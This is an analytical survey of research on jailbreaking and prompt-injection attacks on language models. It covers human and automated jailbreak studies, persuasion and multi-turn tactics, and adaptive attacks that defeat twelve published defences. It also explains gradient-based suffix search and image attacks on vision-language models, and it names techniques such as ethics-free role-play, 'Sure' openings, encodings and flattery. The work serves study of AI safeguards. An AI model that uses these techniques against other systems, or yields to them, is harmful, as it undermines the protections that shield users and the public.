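Shen and colleagues combined 55 of the prompts with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and asked each question five times. On GPT-3.5, the average jailbreak obtained an answer 68.5% of the time and the best one 99.8%. The model also answered 41.0% of the time without a jailbreak, so the average jailbreak added about 27 percentage points. The questions covered subjects such as legal advice and political campaigning, which the policy restricted but the model often discussed freely. Some prompts backfired. For example, a model playing a narrow role declined to write campaign e-mails that it would otherwise have written.

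After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompts still worked 47.7% of the time, and when Shen and colleagues changed a tenth of their words, the success rate rose to 85.7%. The new safeguard evidently depended a good deal on the exact wording of prompts already in circulation.

### Ninety-two people and a fake news story

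Prompts collected online come from people who had something to post, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users succeed when they try to jailbreak a model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, studied this question in an experiment with 92 participants, who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They called the 46 who chose 5 or less "novices" and the other 46 "experts". Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write prompts, which made four groups of 23.

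Every participant tried to make GPT-3.5 write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They saw no examples of jailbreaks beforehand and could keep trying for as long as they liked. Trained annotators scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer.

Thirty-nine novices and 11 experts began by asking outright for the fake story, and all of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and failed again. Most experts imitated published jailbreaks, reusing their stock phrases and character names. The novices knew fewer published jailbreaks and came up with more varied ideas. One new approach was to say that the story would protect somebody, for example by teaching readers to recognise false reports. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

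Experts were more likely to get a detailed answer and to succeed repeatedly, while some novices got only refusals. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), though an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Nine participants asked ChatGPT to write the whole jailbreak, and it declined.

Yu and colleagues concluded that users often succeed regardless of their expertise. Their experiment supports this for an easy case, getting misinformation from GPT-3.5. That model was weakly protected even by the standards of the time, and in the researchers' test of 448 jailbreaks from the internet, misinformation was one of the two kinds of content that were easiest to elicit. All the participants had used ChatGPT and none was over 45, so they were not typical of the public.

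### Why ordinary sentences work

People without technical training can attack a chatbot because it takes input and replies in ordinary language. When it refuses a request, it often explains what was wrong, so the attacker can see what to change. An image classifier is harder to fool by hand. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 brightness values, and the classifier returns only a label, which does not indicate which values to change.

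The content of the words also matters. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) attributes the effect of persuasion to the models' training on human dialogue, from which they pick up patterns of social influence. People in that dialogue tend to give way to experts, emergencies and flattery, and a model trained to continue such text is likely to respond similarly. Yu and colleagues took apart a very effective role-play prompt and found that removing the statements that the character had no ethics, or that it never refused, cut the success rate by almost half. Giving the other character an ordinary name instead of "Niccolo Machiavelli" also made the prompt slightly less effective.

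In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) systematically tested persuasion using 40 techniques from social science. These included logical appeals, expert endorsement and the foot-in-the-door method, in which a small request leads up to a larger one. In their harmless example, the plain request is "Please quit smoking", and the logical appeal adds the risks of disease and the minutes of life lost to each cigarette. They then trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with a chosen technique.

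The rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time within ten trials on Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the highest harm score. They warn that everyday users could persuade models in the same way, and mention a Reddit user who got a dangerous answer with an emotional appeal. The experiment is good evidence that persuasion affected the models of 2023, but much weaker evidence about everyday users, because a specially trained language model wrote the prompts and had several trials to find one that worked.

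It is hard to train a model to resist persuasion because developers also want it to take reasons into account. As with dual-use requests, the model usually cannot check who is asking, and a model trained to ignore every stated reason would ignore true ones as well as false ones.

### Conversations that build up gradually

A user can also spread a request over several messages. For the stop-sign question, they might first ask what road signs are made of, then how road crews replace damaged ones, and finally which tools they use to take down the posts. Each question is ordinary, and the last answer contains the information sought in the plain request. The earlier cooperative answers also make another one more likely, as an agreeable opening does.

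Participants in Yu and colleagues' study suggested this method after the experiment. When the researchers tried it on GPT-3.5, the model began refusing halfway through, as the questions became more harmful. More experienced attackers soon did better. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired people to attack four defences, all built on the small open model Llama 3 8B, for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The attackers used a chat window to try 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request, with a limit of 30 minutes per person, and other people and a language model checked the successes.

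Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. On the three defences where they could run both, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate. On the fourth, whose developers had reported a success rate of 0% for automated attacks, people reached 70.4%. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and about 92% of them needed more than one message. The team published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts.

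Part of this advantage came from rules that let the people hold a conversation but required the programs to succeed with a single message. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of being human from the benefit of having more turns. The ability to adapt probably mattered too, since success rates in Marx and Dunaiski's later study rose when people responded to each reply instead of sending a fixed script.

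Most of the attackers had already tested at least three leading language models for their developers before release. They found it harder to recover biological knowledge that another defence was meant to remove from a model. Nobody on the team had technical experience in biosecurity, and 30 minutes per question was too short, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and ended the experiment after 240 hours of work. The human attackers again beat the combined automated attacks, by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than they had on HarmBench.

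### Twelve defences against four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a larger test. They argued that developers overestimate their defences when they test them against fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose algorithms with small budgets, because a real attacker knows about the defence and keeps trying. They therefore attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapt to the target. Most of these methods work by repeatedly proposing an attack, scoring the result and revising the attack.

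The attacks came from three programs and a crowd of more than 500 people in an online contest. The first program was gradient-based. The second used reinforcement learning, in which a language model suggested attacks and the program adjusted that model's weights according to the results. The third was a search program that kept a pool of promising attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them.

Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make it act against the user's wishes. The table gives the automated results.

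| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
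| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
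| MELON | Runs the model again on a different task and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

Of these defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The gradient-based program also beat RPO 96% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues consider such programs unreliable against language models and recommend attacks that work directly on text. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the real one. The figure for MELON is for an attacker who knew how the defence worked; an attacker without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time.

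Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% for MetaSecAlign on a fixed set of attacks. Success also depended on the underlying model. The results of the search attack on Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the filters come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini instead, search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence.

The comparison between people and programs covers 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, so the contestants collectively scored 100%. The search program scored 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

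These figures compare hundreds of people with one run of one program. If a run had the same 69% chance in every scenario, at least one of three independent runs would succeed in 1 − 0.31³ = 97% of scenarios. Scenarios differ in difficulty, so the real gain would be smaller, but Nasr and colleagues also expect restarts to help significantly. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best scored 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two scored less than the program.

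Most individual attempts failed. Across the contest's challenges, no more than 2.4% of the entries aimed at any GPT-5 model succeeded, with or without a defence in place. An entry counted as a success only if the model also finished the user's own task. The contest tested only prompt injection, so it offers only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Its entrants ranged from highly skilled to inexperienced, and a first prize of $8,000 would have attracted people who expected to do well, so they were not a sample of laypeople.

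### Knowledge and skill

People who cite these studies often treat three different claims as one: that jailbreakers need no knowledge of machine learning, that they need no skill, and that people outperform machines.

The claim about machine learning holds up best. None of the people who wrote DAN, invented a threatened journalist or coaxed a model through a conversation needed a gradient or access to the weights. A July 2026 test suggests this is still true of some leading models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-plays, invented documents, encodings and follow-up questions. Most came from papers, code repositories and forums. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that a person could find some of these building blocks in about 15 minutes.

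Timm and colleagues made 1,000 random combinations of the blocks. They also had one experienced red-teamer choose 500 combinations by judgement. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the expert |
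|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The researchers estimate that random search finds a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On either of the other two models, it would cost more than $14,000 and might not find one. Running hundreds of combinations takes some programming but no understanding of how a neural network learns.

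The same table is evidence that some skill is needed. A combination the expert chose was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. Expert and random combinations did best in the same areas, so the expert did not uncover different weaknesses. Much of the skill lay in knowing which blocks to leave out. Copying a famous prompt is also less useful than it was in early 2023, because developers patch prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues mostly had to rebuild each trick in a new form.

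All of these attacks were set in advance, so the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show what a persistent attacker could do. "AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It", in *AI Frontiers*, mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 states that British government testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before its release, some within hours.

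Those testers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's results, Davies (2025) reported that the time its experts needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. The time also varied by subject, from about 10 minutes for some harmful content to five hours for biological misuse. Davies attributed the increase to developers' work on safeguards, because more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

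OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not say how long an expert needs to break it. If experts spend hours on a well-defended model, a beginner with a role-play prompt is unlikely to succeed. The claim that jailbreaking takes no skill was roughly right for mild requests to GPT-3.5, but it is wrong for dangerous requests to the best-protected models of 2026.

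### Language models that write the attacks

People were usually better at attacking chatbots than the gradient-based programs that image researchers used. People's main advantage was that they could write meaningful text and respond to the chatbot's answers. Language models can do both, so people do not have this advantage over automated attacks that use language models.

In an early example, Yu and colleagues took 766 prompts that had failed in their user study and had one language model rewrite them while another rated the replies. Within 100 rounds each, 729 of the prompts produced the fake news story. The search program in the 2025 test worked in much the same way, and its successful attacks read like office memos. One used the kind of social framing that human jailbreakers use, presenting the attacker's task as a security check that the model had to complete before it could help the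 user.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used a much simpler setup in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*. They gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak another model, including a list of persuasive tactics. The reasoning models then planned and held ten-turn conversations on their own, trying to get nine widely used models to comply with 70 harmful requests. Three language models judged the answers, and only the highest harm score counted as a success.

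For 68 of the 70 requests (97%), at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced a success. Because it pools all the pairs, this figure is a poor measure of any particular model's vulnerability. With all four attackers combined, the attacks succeeded on 90% of the requests against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o and 3% against Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave a maximally harmful answer to more than about 4% of them, so the much higher rates for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were clearly due to the conversations.

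The attacking models used flattery or built rapport in about 85% of their messages, and presented requests as educational or as research in 69%. They mostly used the tactics in their instructions and rarely came up with their own. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, but Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%, largely because its messages kept revealing its plans to the targets.

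Automated attackers reduce the skill a person needs, since the person only has to write or copy one set of instructions. That was not enough against a well-defended model in 2025, but by 2026 automated attacks threatened such models too. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both Claude models resisted most of the attacks, and fixed disguises such as encodings almost never worked. Most of the successes came from programs that revised their attacks after each reply. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked its defences with both automated attackers and human testers inside and outside the company.

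## What image research had foreseen and what it supplied

More than four years before ChatGPT appeared, several image researchers warned that real attackers would not follow the rules their field had set. Gilmer and four colleagues, most of them at Google, found well over fifty recent papers that used much the same rules, those of the standard image problem. They called this problem a toy game with no clear connection to security. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five, had helped establish the game and had hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems, but by July 2018 the best solutions did not seem to do so.

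### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues proposed to sort attackers by what they may submit to the model. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Cropping or re-filming a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright detector |
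| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a genuine input | An innocent-sounding voicemail that gives commands to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam, which must still advertise something, or malware, which must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

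Most image research concerned changes that people could not see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need such a change, and could not find one. Attackers may prefer to be subtle, but if an invisible change fails, they can usually try a visible one or start from another picture.

Papers on defences often used the example of a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign to justify the research. Making such a sign takes effort and expertise, and it may not fool the car's system. Gilmer and colleagues, who included a photograph of a fallen stop sign, pointed out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

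They also collected attacks by people who presumably had no special expertise. Users of "Not Hotdog", a popular phone app that reported whether a picture showed a hot dog, posted pictures on Twitter that fooled it, including one of a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. In their own experiment, the researchers drew lines at random angles across handwritten digits and showed them to the network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened. They typically needed only six tries to make the network err, although no attack within the pixel limit had yet broken it.

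Most jailbreakers belong in the last row of the table. A person typing into a chat window has no original prompt to stay close to and nobody to deceive, so they can use a role-play, a Base64 string or a question in Zulu. Prompt injection can belong in the third row if the user might read the web page or e-mail that carries the hidden instructions. The paper also discussed repeated games in which attackers and defenders respond to each other, which describes the history of DAN fairly well.

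### Where a jailbreak still does not fit

Gilmer and colleagues assumed that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. One can apply this to a chatbot by treating its decision to answer or refuse as a label, and it then describes mismatched generalization well. The right label for a plainly harmful request is "refuse" in any language or encoding, so a model that refuses the request in English but answers it in Zulu has made a labelling error.

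The idea of an attack as a misclassified input describes other jailbreaks less well. People disagree about the right label for many dual-use requests. The label also leaves out the quality of the answer. A spammer succeeds once the filter passes the message, but a jailbreaker also needs the model to answer competently. A model that responds to a harmful request in Somali with nonsense has failed to refuse, but the attacker has gained nothing.

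Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives fit worst, because the attacker gives the model an instruction that its training rewards it for following, and none of the five kinds of attacker requires a model that takes instructions. Gilmer and colleagues did allow for such a case. They wrote that adversarial-example games might be missing something important about a system's security if attackers had an easier route to their goal that required no labelling error. They were thinking of the fallen stop sign, where the classifier has no sign to misread.

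### A contest without a perturbation limit

Two months later, another group that included Goodfellow tried to turn the broader view into a research programme. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle. Defenders would publish classifiers that answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". If all the human judges agreed that a picture showed a bicycle and the classifier confidently called it a bird, the attacker would win. A single mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

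Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explained that using human judges to determine the true label let attackers submit arbitrary images instead of slightly modified test pictures. Previously, a limit on how much attackers could change a picture had kept its true label known. The organisers also saw that a classifier could avoid every mistake by always abstaining, so they required each one to label 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. Tests of over-refusal now serve the same purpose for chatbots.

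Brown and colleagues warned that a defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. For example, a classifier hardened against small changes to every pixel could still fail on a slightly rotated picture. Developers who train a chatbot against one encoding at a time face much the same problem.

The contest would start only after defenders had conclusively beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. The contest's web page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, describes the warm-up as under way. Google Brain's own entry from October 2018 was 98.8% accurate on the easiest of the page's five tests and 2.5% accurate on the hardest. Researchers had written down rules close to those of jailbreaking, but few worked under them. The narrower problem was already hard, and a computer could score it without human judges.

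### Spam, malware and text before chatbots

Spammers and malware authors were attacking automatic filters well before 2013, and they never limited themselves to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues praised earlier work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who had noticed spammers deliberately misspelling the words that filters looked for and had built a filter to withstand it. Misspelled spam works because the recipient can still read the word but the filter does not recognise it. An encoded jailbreak likewise relies on the reader understanding something the safeguard does not cover, though its reader is a model rather than a person.

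Encrypted malware is an even closer parallel to a Base64 jailbreak. Malware writers encrypt the harmful part of a program so that a detector cannot recognise it, and the program decrypts that part when it runs. A Base64 jailbreak also relies on a machine to decode what the safeguard missed, but with GPT-4 the safeguard and the decoder were the same network. Gilmer and colleagues noted that research on small perturbations had mostly developed without close connections to this older security work.

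Researchers had also attacked language models before there were chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings of words that would cause a chosen error when added to any input. Three unrelated words placed before positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other models judged whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where it did, adding a single ordinary word cut their accuracy from about 90% to less than 1%.

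The same method found a string that made GPT-2 write racist text even when the user's opening was harmless. The researchers built the string on a version with 117 million parameters, and it also worked on one with 345 million. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that people could share such strings, so anyone could attack a model without knowing how to compute a gradient. Four years later, Reddit and Discord users did share jailbreaks, although theirs were ordinary sentences. A follow-up, *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), produced strings that looked natural to readers and were therefore harder to detect.

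GPT-2 had no safety training, so these attacks did not have to overcome refusals. Researchers had the tools for one kind of jailbreak by 2019, but no safety-trained models to use them on.

The image problem may also have held back work on text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked why nobody had built their attack earlier, since it mostly combined known parts. They suggested that people who attacked text classifiers had worried most about changing the true label, so they allowed only small edits such as synonyms. Fooling a film-review classifier with junk text proves little, because the junk has no correct label, but getting harmful help from a chatbot with junk text does reveal a flaw, because no added text should make it give such help. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Zou and colleagues also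 mention a simpler one, that language models had only recently become powerful enough to be worth attacking this way.

### What was still a surprise

All four phenomena in the earlier sections fall outside the standard image problem, so they were unanticipated in the weakest of the three senses. They differ in whether they were also unanticipated in the other two.

| Phenomenon | Covered by a broader idea but neglected? | Contrary to an expectation on record? |
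|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Hardly, because the broader schemes had no attacker who gives the model instructions | No, since Ouyang and colleagues and Anthropic had both described the conflict |
| Encodings and formats | Yes in image research, although security researchers had studied close relatives | No, since work on damaged photographs suggested that training on some forms would not cover others |
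| Low-resource languages | Yes, but only in the sense that "any input" includes them | To some extent, though the expectation came from work on language models |
| Attackers without technical training | Yes, since Gilmer and colleagues had described them | Partly, because many researchers expected programs to be the more dangerous attackers |

The last row is the best candidate for a real surprise. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues wrote that they suspected automated attacks, being much faster and more effective than manual ones, might make many existing safety methods insufficient. This records what experienced image researchers expected next, though it was not an advance prediction, since handwritten jailbreaks were already common. In the later contests, people did better than the gradient-based programs. But image researchers did not all agree, and the Not Hotdog pictures had already shown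 how far a person could get without mathematics.

Encodings are the weakest example of an unanticipated jailbreak, because earlier work on spam, malware and damaged photographs gave good reason to expect them to cause trouble.

### Why gradient search struggles with words

Image research also supplied methods. The obvious one to try on a chatbot was gradient search, which did badly at first. In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported tests of two existing search programs, ARCA and GBDA. Each could add 30 tokens to a conversation to try to make a model produce a chosen toxic phrase. When the tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 but only 8% on Vicuna, an open chatbot with some safety training. GBDA succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-2 and 1% on Vicuna.

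Either Vicuna was robust or the attack programs were weak. To find out, the researchers borrowed a technique for checking attacks. They ran the programs on GPT-2 puzzles that they had already solved by brute force. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, ARCA solved only 30.6%. The programs were missing attacks that existed, so their failure on Vicuna was weak evidence that it was safe.

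The difficulty is that text consists of discrete tokens. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change well. Tokens don't allow small changes, so the attacker has to replace one with another. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and 20 positions, there are more than 10^89 possible strings, far too many to try.

A simplified example shows how the gradient can mislead. Suppose each token is a point on a line, and the loss the attacker wants to reduce is (e − 1)² at point e. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. Two replacements are available, at 0.5 and 3. A straight line along this slope predicts losses of 0 and −5, so the token at 3 looks much better. The true losses are 0.25 and 4, so choosing the token at 3 would raise the loss from 1 to 4.

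Zou and colleagues dealt with this by using the gradient only to suggest candidates. Their program keeps the user's request unchanged and adds a suffix s, which it tries to improve so as to minimise

L(s) = −log p(agreeable opening | request followed by s).

Here p is the probability that the model begins its reply with the agreeable opening, so a lower L means a more likely opening. At each step, the program uses the gradient to list promising single-token replacements, runs the model to measure the true loss for a sample of them, and keeps the best. In the example above, it would have tested both tokens and chosen the one at 0.5. This checking makes the attack slow, since the program measured 512 candidates at each of 500 steps.

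Most of this came from earlier work. HotFlip, a method from 2017, used gradients to choose replacements, and AutoPrompt, from 2020, added the exact check but looked at only one position per step. Considering every position at each step raised the success rate from AutoPrompt's 3% to 57% in making the safety-trained Llama 2 output an exact harmful string.

The goal of the search, however, came from human jailbreakers, who had already discovered that a model that begins its reply agreeably tends to continue that way. Zou and colleagues cite them for this. The program started from arbitrary text and followed noisy gradients, yet one of the suffixes it found contained a clumsy but readable request to begin with "Sure", a version of what people were already typing by hand.

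The program could also search for one suffix that worked on many requests. A suffix built from 25 harmful requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2.

### Pictures as a way into a chatbot

Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text. In the usual open design, a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them along with the user's text. An attacker with access to the weights can compute a gradient from the model's reply back to each pixel, which avoids the problem of optimizing over discrete words.

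The June 2023 study tried this on four versions of three open models. It used projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues had used on classifiers, and started from pictures of random noise. The attack made every model produce the chosen toxic text every time, in at most 500 steps. The researchers set no meaningful limit on the change to the picture, but small changes were enough. LLaVA required about a third as much change as the next most vulnerable model, even though the models work in similar ways.

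This attack is the clearest case of a method carrying over from image classifiers to chatbots without modification. The test was easy to pass, because an output counted as toxic if it contained a listed word. Small models also gave poor advice even when the attack worked. But the language model receives a picture as a list of numbers, so the successful attacks showed that some lists make it misbehave. The researchers conjectured that better search programs would find strings of words that did the same. Zou and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, confirmed this a month later.

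### Text attacks that transferred to closed models

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that a picture built to fool one classifier often fools another. This transfer matters to attackers because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models. Zou and colleagues built their suffixes using only open models, Vicuna and the similar Guanaco, and then tried them on closed models with 388 harmful requests.

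| Target model | Plain request | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets several tries per request, and in the figures for PaLM 2, each try also gets eight answers. Even so, the gap between the first two columns is large for every model except Claude 2. The rate for GPT-3.5 may be high because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it a partial copy of the target. Image researchers already knew that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy.

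Transfer was also erratic. Joining three suffixes into a longer one raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but on GPT-4 the rate reached only 24.2%, because that model more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. Running the search for too long made suffixes fit the open models more closely but work less well on other models. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording by hand each request on which the suffixes had failed with GPT-3.5, and nearly all of these requests then succeeded.

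Later work gives a better idea of when a suffix transfers. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests. They measured each prompt along the refusal direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones inside a model. In three of the models, the best predictor of success was how far a suffix pushed a prompt away from refusal. In the fourth, Vicuna, how strongly the request pointed towards refusal before the suffix was added mattered more. Similarity in meaning between the request a suffix was built for and the new one predicted little.

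Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama, and Qwen was the easier model to jailbreak. Many suffixes hardly transferred at all. In one test on Llama 3.2, suffixes that the standard search had built on that same model succeeded on only 1.4% of 40,000 combinations of request and suffix. Ball and colleagues then changed the search to favour suffixes that pushed the model further away from refusal, and the best version reached 2.1%. Text jailbreaks can transfer, but an attacker usually has to discard many before finding one that does.

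### Picture attacks that stayed on one model

Adversarial pictures had transferred between classifiers, and adversarial text had transferred between language models. Because a vision-language model combines parts of both, researchers expected pictures to transfer between chatbots too. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this on more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looking for a single picture that would make a model give harmful and useful answers to many different requests.

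The search always succeeded on the model it attacked, usually in fewer than 500 steps. The resulting pictures had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. When the search attacked eight models at once, it found pictures that worked on all eight about as quickly as for one, but these pictures failed on every model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made the task easier by testing four models that began with the same weights and differed only in some extra training data. With a picture built on the first model, that model's responses scored about 87.5% for harmful usefulness and the other models' scored 40% to 60%, compared with about 15% before the attack. Further training on the same data weakened a picture's effect, and splitting the training into two stages removed it. Transfer was nearly complete only when the researchers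 attacked eight close relatives of the target at once, and an outsider is unlikely to have such relatives of a closed model. The researchers stressed that they had failed to find transferable pictures despite serious effort, and did not claim that none exist.

### Shared inputs and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) offered an explanation. It distinguished attacks on the data, such as a changed pixel in a classifier's input or an added word in a prompt, from attacks on a model's representation, the lists of numbers the model computes internally. Models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input, so a change to the input should affect them similarly. But they may represent that input differently inside, so a change that works on one model's internal numbers may not work on another's.

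Two tiny networks can show the difference. The first turns an input into two numbers, a and b, and computes the score 3a + 4b. The second stores the same information as (b, −a) and computes four times the first entry minus three times the second, which is also 3a + 4b. The two networks therefore give the same score for every input, and any change to the input affects both scores equally.

Suppose a and b are both 1, which gives a score of 7, and the attacker changes the internal numbers directly. Adding −0.6 to the first number and −0.8 to the second lowers the first network's score to 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2, the largest drop that a change of that size can cause. The second network's internal numbers are (1, −1), and the same addition changes them to (0.4, −1.8). Its score stays at 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 1.8 = 7.

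Gupta and colleagues proved a general version. If the second network's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the attack is as likely to help the defender as to hurt, and the average size of its effect, relative to the effect on the original network, is roughly

√(2 ÷ (πH)),

where H is the number of entries in the list. For H = 4,096, a size that is common in language models, this is about 1.2%.

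Their experiments mostly support this. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pictures transferred well between classifiers. Changes to an internal layer transferred much less, except sometimes at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. For language models, they replaced the words of a suffix with freely adjustable lists of numbers. These lists jailbroke the attacked model but mostly failed on others. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that had received slightly different further training, and those versions also had very similar internal representations.

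Gupta and colleagues argue that models that accept pictures share text as data, while a picture acts more like a change to a model's internal numbers. They built text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, where success ranged from 0 to 100%. When they adjusted the numbers the projector outputs instead of the picture's pixels, the picture attacks did transfer. The language models evidently process these numbers in similar ways, but each projector turns the same picture into different numbers.

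The projector experiment is the strongest part of the case because it locates the step at which transfer fails. The general distinction between data and representations is less secure. All these models take pixels as input, so on the simplest reading of the theory, an adversarial picture should count as data and transfer between them. Gupta and colleagues have to treat it as a representation because of how the models process it, which they can establish only by examining the models' internals. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that their attacks on language models gave unstable results. They also tested only models with a separate projector, although Rando and colleagues had found the same failure of transfer in models that process pictures and text together from the start.

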